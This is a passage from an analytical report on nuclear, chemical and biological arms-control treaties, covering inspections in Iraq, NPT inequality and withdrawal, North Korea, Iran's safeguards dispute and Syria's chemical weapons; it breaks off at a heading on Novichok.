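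Iraq could have hidden the 6,000 bombs that were unaccounted for, destroyed them without keeping records or miscounted. They equal about 6% of the munitions Iraq said it had fired, and an error of that size would not be surprising for an army at war. UNMOVIC notes that Iraq gave many of its figures as estimates or from memory. The 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq said it had lost were about 0.4% of the 130,000 munitions it had filled.

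UNSCOM leaned towards suspicion. Its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), a long report on unfinished disarmament, warned that if Iraq could not settle the main discrepancies, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other gaps. Inspectors had reason to think so, because the missing growth medium had turned out to be evidence of a real weapons programme, and laboratories had found traces of nerve agent on warheads that Iraq said had never contained any.

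But all this evidence concerned weapons Iraq had made before 1991, so it was poor evidence of what Iraq still had in 2002, especially after years of inspections and sanctions. Hussein Kamel told UNSCOM and the IAEA in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and that he had ordered the chemical ones destroyed (Iraq Inquiry). A UN-appointed expert panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone, but warned that Iraq might rebuild them if inspectors stayed out (Arms Control Association).

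Governments claimed much more than the evidence supported. In October 2002, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The British government judged that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents. Iraq submitted a new declaration that December. A Reuters list of its omissions, relayed by RFE/RL, included mustard gas shells and bombs that had once held biological agents. The omissions were largely discrepancies UNSCOM had already identified.

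In Iraq, governments mistakenly treated missing records as evidence of hidden weapons. Critics of biological inspections worry about the opposite mistake, false assurance that a country has no weapons. UNSCOM's accounts were one cause of the mistake in Iraq, but not the only one. In 2008 the chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee said the Bush administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent" (NTI).

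### The last inspections and the war

The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999 to replace UNSCOM. UNMOVIC put its inspectors on the UN payroll and accepted intelligence from governments without passing any back. It could not start work in Iraq until 27 November 2002, when an American invasion already seemed likely.

Iraq cooperated far more this time. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but needed more time to finish its investigation. UNMOVIC found that one of Iraq's new missiles exceeded the permitted range. Iraq also dug up the remains of bombs that it said had held biological agents, and by March inspectors had verified 128 of the 157. Without access to the site, inspectors might have mistaken the missing bombs for a hidden arsenal. They left that month, before Iraq had finished digging, and the invasion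 began.

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, then searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had declared the vast majority of its remaining chemical weapons and destroyed them under international supervision. Some uncertainty remained, because former Iraqi officials gave the Survey Group conflicting accounts of about 500 lost shells. Baute (2004) wrote in *Timeline Iraq* that the Survey Group had also found nothing to contradict the IAEA's nuclear findings.

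### What other inspectors could copy

The inspections disarmed Iraq more thoroughly than the bombing had, and probably helped to keep it disarmed. UNMOVIC points out that Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when inspectors were away. UNMOVIC had an interest in crediting inspections, and the embargo must have helped too, since it limited what Iraq could buy. But the absence of stockpiles in 2003 fits this account well.

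The work took far more time and effort than the Council expected. Resolution 687 allowed 45 days to plan the disarmament and another 45 to carry it out, but the first round of inspections lasted more than seven years. Kelley estimates that the nuclear teams alone spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. A much heavier burden fell on ordinary Iraqis, because the embargo that gave the inspectors their leverage also impoverished the country.

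Few states would accept such inspections unless they had just lost a war. Dillon and Baute call the access rights "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede", and UNMOVIC doubts that they will be a model for inspections elsewhere. Even in Iraq, the pressure weakened once the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed, and Iraq exploited their differences.

South Africa's government announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, and it invited the IAEA to check. Like Iraq, it had destroyed most of the records, but the gaps did not lead to a crisis because it wanted inspectors to believe it and helped them. The IAEA still took until 2010 to conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

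Some of what inspectors learned in Iraq was applied in other countries through the Additional Protocol of 1997. The Action Team had also shown how much inspectors could learn from particles wiped off surfaces, which is now a standard safeguards method. Baute argues that inspectors with the protocol's powers would have stopped Iraq from hiding most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for a site they already visited twice a year, but less so for remote plants that nobody had told them about. The protocol is also voluntary, so it lacks the coercion used in Iraq, and it does not allow inspectors to destroy what they find.

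## Who is bound, who stays outside and who can leave?

Of the three treaties, only the NPT has one rule for five of its members and another for the rest. A state can leave any of the three with about three months' notice. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, and it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

### Two classes of member

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States (which first tested in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). The negotiators finished the text in 1968 and chose a cutoff date that covered every country that had already tested. India first tested in 1974, so it does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

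A country that tested after the cut-off can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it would have to give up its weapons. South Africa joined on those terms in 1991, after dismantling the six bombs it had secretly built. Changing the cut-off date would require an amendment, which any one of the five recognised nuclear powers could block.

In return for their lower status, the other members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Article VI, which contains that promise, only requires negotiation and sets no deadline or target number of weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said in a non-binding opinion that the duty to negotiate includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion.

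The non-nuclear members once had some leverage because they could threaten to let the treaty lapse when its extension came up for decision after 25 years. They gave up that threat in 1995 by agreeing to make the treaty permanent, in exchange for political commitments that included a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). The cut came mainly from the end of the Cold War and from deals between Washington and Moscow. But the number of warheads available for military use has risen every year since 2017, from 9,272 to 9,745. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

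### Does the inequality weaken the NPT?

Foley, in *Tragedy and Potential*, calls the NPT arrangement a "two-tier system of nuclear privilege". The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, in *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025), accuses the five nuclear powers of refusing to carry out a binding obligation. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, made the more practical argument that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain if the five did not keep theirs.

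The membership record does not support this warning very well. States kept joining the NPT while the superpowers were still adding to their arsenals, and none has left in protest at the lack of disarmament. Norwegian People's Aid reports that discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified in 2025 and early 2026 in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. All four are American allies, and their motive is more likely to be fear that the United States will not defend them than resentment at its failure to disarm. The governments that complain most about the inequality, such as Ireland and Mexico, are not discussing getting nuclear weapons.

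Resentment has had a clearer effect on whether members accept further obligations. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has long declined the Additional Protocol. A state can take this position without wanting a bomb, but inspectors still lose the wider access that the protocol would give them.

Defenders of the NPT reply that an equal ban was never on offer. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads between them and no intention of giving them up. The unequal treaty at least got nearly every other state to renounce nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), which is otherwise critical of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in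 the 1960s feared.

Great powers seem willing to accept an equal ban when they think they can do without the weapon. When the United States and Russia joined the CWC in the 1990s, their armed forces saw little use for chemical weapons, just as Nixon's advisers had seen little use for biological ones in 1969. None of the five recognized nuclear powers has come close to thinking it can do without nuclear weapons.

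### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone

In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which took effect in 2021. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. By November 2026, it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together just over half the world's states, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

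So far, the defenders of the NPT have been right. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All nine vote against it at the UN, as do most of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence.

Supporters of the ban ask for patience. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) points out that in recent years the treaty's membership has grown much as that of the NPT and BWC did at the same age. But a comparison of totals leaves out the main difference, which is that the NPT had the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as members from the day it took effect. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, which gives the case for patience some support, but they joined as recognised nuclear powers and did not have to give up any warheads.

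The ban's supporters also hope to pressure the nuclear powers through their allies, but this was going badly in 2025. Some umbrella states had attended the first two meetings of TPNW members as observers. Norwegian People's Aid found that none of the 31 umbrella states that oppose the treaty came to the third, and it links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe.

A treaty that came half a century after the NPT is still a fair test of a total ban. The nuclear powers had already built their defence around these weapons by 1968, when the American arsenal was far larger than it is today, so a ban that applied equally to all states would hardly have had an easier start then.

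A nuclear-armed state that joined the TPNW would have to eliminate its weapons under verification. The treaty lets its members choose the verifying body, stating that they "shall designate a competent international authority" (text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The verification details matter little until such a state applies to join.

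Members can do some of the treaty's other work without the nuclear powers. Their first review conference closed in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration in which they attacked the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

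### The failed review conference of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed to agree on one for the third time in a row. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three consecutive failures had never happened before. Single failures are common, though, and only four of the eleven conferences have agreed on a full review of the treaty, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010.

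The immediate obstacle was a paragraph stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so neither country had to block it in public. The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on improving future reviews by having them adopted separately, but Russia and China objected.

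Viet had already cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to win agreement. Paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies, were dropped in the last round, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear powers had quarrelled for weeks about each other's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball found that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The first draft had called disarmament urgent, mentioned a successor to New START, and said that extending the NPT indefinitely did not mean the five could keep their weapons indefinitely. Such passages were removed or weakened by the end.

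The two earlier failures also involved regional disputes. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 one over references to Zaporizhzhia. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Chatham House largely agrees, though it suspects that another dispute would have made the 2026 conference fail if Iran had not.

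On this evidence, the unequal bargain did not directly cause any of the three failures. It may have contributed to the last one by leaving a draft that few members wanted to fight for. Elbahtimy, who was there, describes widespread indifference to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters.

The failure does not change anyone's legal obligations, as Nakamitsu pointed out, and IAEA inspections do not depend on a conference document. Elbahtimy calls such reassurance misguided, because a treaty's strength comes from its political authority as well as its text. The more concrete harm is that members cannot agree on how to repair the treaty, and the next review conference is in 2031.

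### The states outside

Norwegian People's Aid lists each treaty's non-members as of the end of 2025. "Signed only" means a state has signed but not completed the ratification that would fully bind it.

| State | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Outside | Outside | Signed only |
| India, Pakistan | Outside | Member | Member |
| North Korea | Announced exit in 2003 | Member | Outside |
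| South Sudan | Outside | Member | Outside |
| Egypt | Member | Signed only | Outside |
| Haiti, Somalia, Syria | Member | Signed only | Member |
| Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea | Member | Outside | Member |

India has always objected that the NPT lets some states keep nuclear weapons and bars all others from having them. It also had a security motive for staying out, since it lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested a bomb two years later. Since 2008 it has had less reason to join, because an exemption from export rules lets it buy civil nuclear technology without joining. Pakistan has tied its position to India's. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and argues that regional peace must come before regional disarmament.

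Egypt refuses to join the CWC as long as Israel stays outside the NPT. Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but has not ratified it, citing threats from its neighbours, so each country can cite the other as a reason to stay out. Syria's former government took a position similar to Egypt's on the BWC. North Korea denies having chemical weapons, though South Korea estimates that it has thousands of tonnes. The other states outside the treaties are poor or conflict-ridden and have small administrations, and South Sudan became independent only in 2011. These states probably have other priorities rather than objections to the treaties.

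The number of states outside a treaty is a poor measure of how much their absence matters. The BWC has the most, with eight, but they have less than 3% of the world's population, and the four outside the CWC have about 2%. The five outside the NPT, counting North Korea, have more than a fifth, and four of them have nuclear weapons. Chad joining the BWC would add one member, just as India joining the NPT would, but it would affect security far less.

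The NPT's five recognised nuclear powers hold about 96% of the world's nuclear warheads. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the treaty, hold the rest, roughly 500 between them. Membership of a treaty does not guarantee compliance. The United States accuses North Korea, which belongs to the BWC, of having a biological weapons programme.

### How a state can leave

All three treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events in its withdrawal notice, but it judges for itself whether they are serious enough, and no treaty body can reject the notice.

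| | NPT, Article X | BWC, Article XIII | CWC, Article XVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Three months | Three months | 90 days |
| Who receives the notice | All parties and the UN Security Council | All parties and the UN Security Council | The same, plus the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General |
| Effect on inspections | Comprehensive safeguards end | None, as there are no inspections | OPCW inspections end |

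The CWC also requires a state that leaves to keep respecting other international law, especially the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons. Leaving the TPNW takes longer because it requires 12 months' notice, and a state at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war is over.

Easy exits helped to attract members, since governments are reluctant to give up a weapon forever without knowing what their neighbours will do. But they create a particular danger in the NPT, because a member may legally build an enrichment plant and accumulate material under IAEA inspection, then give notice and keep both. A well-prepared state could also turn separated plutonium into weapon components in less than the three-month notice period, so it might need little more time to finish a weapon after the notice expired.

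### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not sign its safeguards agreement until January 1992, years later than the treaty required. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at its nuclear complex in Yongbyon and found that the plutonium and the waste did not match. Separated plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, so a laboratory can estimate when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of separation, not one. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium was grams or kilograms.

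American satellite photographs showed two sites nearby that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste, which might have settled the question. North Korea described them as military sites and kept inspectors out. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection. The Board of Governors backed the request and gave North Korea a month to comply.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, blaming a joint American and South Korean military exercise and bias at the IAEA. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which voted 13 to none, with two abstentions, to ask it to reconsider, but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before the notice was due to take effect, North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

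North Korea still did not allow the special inspection. In spring 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors select and measure the rods, which destroyed the best evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States considered air strikes. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter helped restart talks, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons production, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

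The deal put off the dispute over the missing plutonium. North Korea didn't have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until it was due to receive the new reactors' main nuclear components, and construction never got that far. The freeze did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which was a substantial achievement because the reactor could have produced more every year.

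In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras in December and expelled the agency's inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

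Many governments thought that North Korea had to give a new three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Even if they were right, its membership would have ended in April 2003, unless its earlier violations made the withdrawal invalid. The chair of NPT meetings has avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member by keeping its nameplate without displaying it. This lets the other parties treat the country as still bound without persuading everyone that it is.

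In 1992, inspectors caught a false declaration by North Korea within months of getting access. The NPT's withdrawal clause then gave North Korea something to bargain with just as the inspectors were closing in. But North Korea separated plutonium, refused an inspection and expelled the inspectors while it was still a member, so it might well have built a bomb even if the treaty had not allowed withdrawal.

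### Proposals to make leaving costlier

Since 2003, governments and former officials have proposed several ways to discourage withdrawal. One is for the Security Council to meet automatically whenever a state gives notice. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, went further and suggested that the Council decide in advance to treat withdrawal as a threat to peace if the state had broken its safeguards agreement. Other proposals would keep safeguards in force on everything a state had acquired as a member, or require it to return imported equipment and material.

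In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Security Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, and encouraged suppliers to include in their export contracts a right to demand the return of what they supplied. The resolution did not change the NPT, and suppliers are not required to include that right.

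Members have not agreed on anything stronger, partly because the treaty is hard to amend. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA Board, and then binds only the states that ratify it. A review conference could adopt a common interpretation more easily, but a single objection would stop it. Many non-aligned states regard withdrawal as a sovereign right and see the proposals as one more burden on the members that have already given up nuclear weapons. The NPT's inequality therefore gives even states with no wish to leave a reason to oppose a sensible reform.

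The Security Council could act without the other NPT members, but its permanent members would have to commit in advance to punishing a state that might turn out to be a friend. Some also want to be able to use exit clauses themselves. In 2002 the United States used a "supreme interests" clause similar to the NPT's to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

The proposals would work best against a state that had bought its nuclear plants abroad and depended on foreign trade. A duty to return equipment would have taken little from North Korea, which built its plutonium-producing reactor itself. Iran has debated leaving the NPT, but the duty would do little about its enrichment plants, because no lawful supplier could ask for them back. Safeguards that outlast membership would give inspectors a legal right to stay, but North Korea expelled inspectors while it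 was still a member.

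## What happens to states that break the treaties?

A state that breaks one of these treaties may lose some rights in the organisation that runs it, but heavier penalties depend on other governments. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country if nine of its 15 members vote for them and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. It imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, when Russia and China agreed to them. In September 2026 the IAEA reported Iran to the Council again, but Russia and China opposed even reporting it.

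### From suspicion to penalty

| | NPT safeguards | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises a suspicion | IAEA inspectors | Any state party, or OPCW inspectors | Any state party |
| Who judges it | IAEA Board, by a majority of those voting | OPCW Executive Council (28 of 41 votes) and the conference of all parties (two-thirds of those voting) | Nobody |
| Penalties without the UN | Loss of IAEA aid and membership rights | Loss of rights in the OPCW | None |
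| What a veto can stop | UN sanctions or force | UN sanctions or force | These, and an investigation by the Council |

If IAEA inspectors find a breach, the director general passes their report to the Board of Governors. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, the Board must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can also refer a case without proof of diversion if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. If the state still does nothing, the Board can stop technical aid and ask for the return of material supplied through the agency, but this would have little effect on a country that builds its own centrifuges.

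Under Article IX of the CWC, a state party can ask another to explain a suspicious event, and the accused state has ten days to answer. It can also demand a challenge inspection, though no state ever has. No country has a veto inside the OPCW, and under Article XII the conference of all parties can suspend the rights of a state that ignores the Executive Council's request to correct a violation. The conference can also recommend sanctions, which members are free to ignore, and refer grave cases to the UN.

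The BWC provides far fewer ways to respond to violations. Article V obliges members to consult each other about problems, and any member can call a formal meeting. The meeting works by consensus, so the accused state can block a finding against itself. Article VI lets a member submit a complaint, with evidence, to the Security Council. Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but it has never started one.

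### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran hid much of its early nuclear work. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted 27 to three, with Russia and China in favour, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Council lifted the sanctions under a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted tight limits on its programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

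The current case began with man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. From 2019 the IAEA pressed Iran to explain them. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it. Inspectors do not know where it went. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June, sets out these conclusions and finds Iran in non-compliance. Iran maintained that it had declared everything it had to.

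Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran then also turned against the agency, accusing its director general of bias, according to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026). Israel could not have planned such a campaign in a day, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it. But the timing made it easy for Iran to portray the inspectors as helping the attackers.

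### The return of UN sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal designed it so that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China would therefore need nine votes and no Western veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

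Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions on Iran that snapback restored. In September 2026 they still rejected the legitimacy of the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, which in effect blocked its work, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Snapback got around the veto on paper, but it could not make two of the Council's most powerful members apply the sanctions. *Snapback*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the dispute as part of a wider crisis of legitimacy in international institutions.

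### Fifteen months to report a breach

The Board did not report its June 2025 finding to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by the four Western sponsors of the resolution, says the report was mandatory and that the Board had repeatedly deferred it to give Iran time to cooperate. The delay was a reasonable risk at first, because in September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed another resolution.

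| Board resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025: demands full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026: repeats the finding | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: reports Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

These counts come from the IAEA, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* and Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against all four resolutions, joined each time by one African state. Support grew slowly, but Iran's foreign ministry could still point out that about a third of the Board had not backed the September text.

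The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Security Council had little practical effect. The director general had already been sending the Council his reports on Iran, and bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral adds no sanctions. Russia and China could veto new ones.

### The missing uranium

When the bombing began in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg:

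**440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6**

Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this stock before the attacks. They have not been able to check it since, although the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, Murphy reports. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adds that the agency does not know exactly where at Isfahan Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is. The agency has also had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

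Even if inspectors returned tomorrow, they would struggle to reconstruct what had happened. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) warns that continuity of knowledge might be lost forever. A kilogram missing from the stock could be buried under a bombed building or hidden in a new one, and the accounting records alone would not show which.

### Iran's case for keeping inspectors out

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) records that Pakistan mediated a conditional ceasefire but fighting later resumed. On the day of the September vote, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that these attacks had made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible" (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited two rules of treaty law that let a state suspend an obligation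 if unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He pointed out that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons and had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

His argument is somewhat persuasive for the ruined enrichment plants, where inspectors would face unstable buildings and perhaps another air raid. It is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not hit. Between the start of the 2026 war and mid-November, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. Iran could also send the IAEA a written account of its uranium without letting anyone in.

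But a written account would be risky for Iran, because a leak would give the attackers a list of targets. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Any inspection system that has to work during a war faces this problem, and the agency's promise of confidentiality may not be enough to solve it.

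None of this rebuts the original finding, which concerned Iran's conduct between 2019 and the day before the first attack. Hiding nuclear material from inspectors breaches the safeguards agreement whatever the material was for, so the lack of proven diversion is not a defence.

### The threat to leave

Iranian politicians have threatened to withdraw Iran from the NPT. A member of parliament introduced a bill to do so on 28 March 2026, though the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could veto it (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). Members debated withdrawal again in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, the head of parliament's national security committee said an exit law would pass quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave (*Fars*, in the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya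 Gazeta, 2026).

Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) think that threatening to leave the treaty is more useful to Iran than leaving. By staying in but restricting inspections, Iran can keep other governments unsure of its intentions. If it gave notice, they would probably conclude that it wanted a bomb, and Israel and the United States would have three months to respond. Iran's behaviour fits this view, since it threatened to leave if UN sanctions returned but stayed when they did. The war may still have changed Iran's calculation. VCDNP suggests that the war set back Iran's capabilities in the short term but might have hardened its leaders' determination to get nuclear weapons.

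### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 to avoid an American attack. That August, rockets filled with sarin had killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. The government denied responsibility. Russia, Assad's ally, then helped arrange a deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously and said it would impose measures if Syria broke it.

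Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In the middle of a civil war, ships took the most dangerous ones abroad, and by January 2016 the OPCW had reported that everything Syria declared was destroyed. But the Syrian air force had started dropping chlorine on opposition areas in 2014, and in April 2017 it attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which Syria was supposed to have given up.

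Those findings came from a joint UN-OPCW team that the Security Council set up in 2015 to identify the culprits. The team blamed the government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia disputed the team's methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. Earlier that year, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria, so the Council never carried out its threat.

Other governments then turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its new Investigation and Identification Team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Assad's forces had carried out five attacks in 2017 and 2018, including one in Douma that killed 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected the findings and said that opposition groups had staged attacks.

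In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the first of these attacks. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference of all parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds threshold, so the motion passed with 85%, despite opposition from Russia, China and Iran. No OPCW member had received this penalty before, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic. That is fair, since Assad's government went on obstructing inspectors for more than three years.

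The obstruction ended only when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the inspectors in and amended the old declaration. Assad's officials had listed 26 locations with chemical weapons, but the OPCW believed there were about 100 more, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). Some of the undeclared weapons were found in May 2026. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that by August, OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared.

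Syria got its rights back on 9 July 2026, before this work was finished. The original penalty was supposed to last until the director-general reported that Syria had completed every required measure. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the members instead let the Executive Council decide based on "any progress made", and added that this would not set a precedent. Qatar submitted the Council decision, 66 other states co-sponsored it, and it was adopted by consensus (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026). Relaxing the condition was sensible, because the new government had not committed the violations and the inspectors needed its help. But a future violator could ask for the same treatment after a few months of good behaviour.

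Syria's case shows that completing a destruction programme proves little if the state's declaration was false. The OPCW's experts knew for years that Syria's declaration had gaps, because it did not match the samples and documents they had collected. But they could not find the weapons while Assad controlled access. In Iraq, similar gaps had led governments to believe in weapons that no longer existed. A gap in a declaration is therefore a good reason to demand access, but it does not reliably indicate what inspectors will find.

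### Russia, Novichok and Navalny

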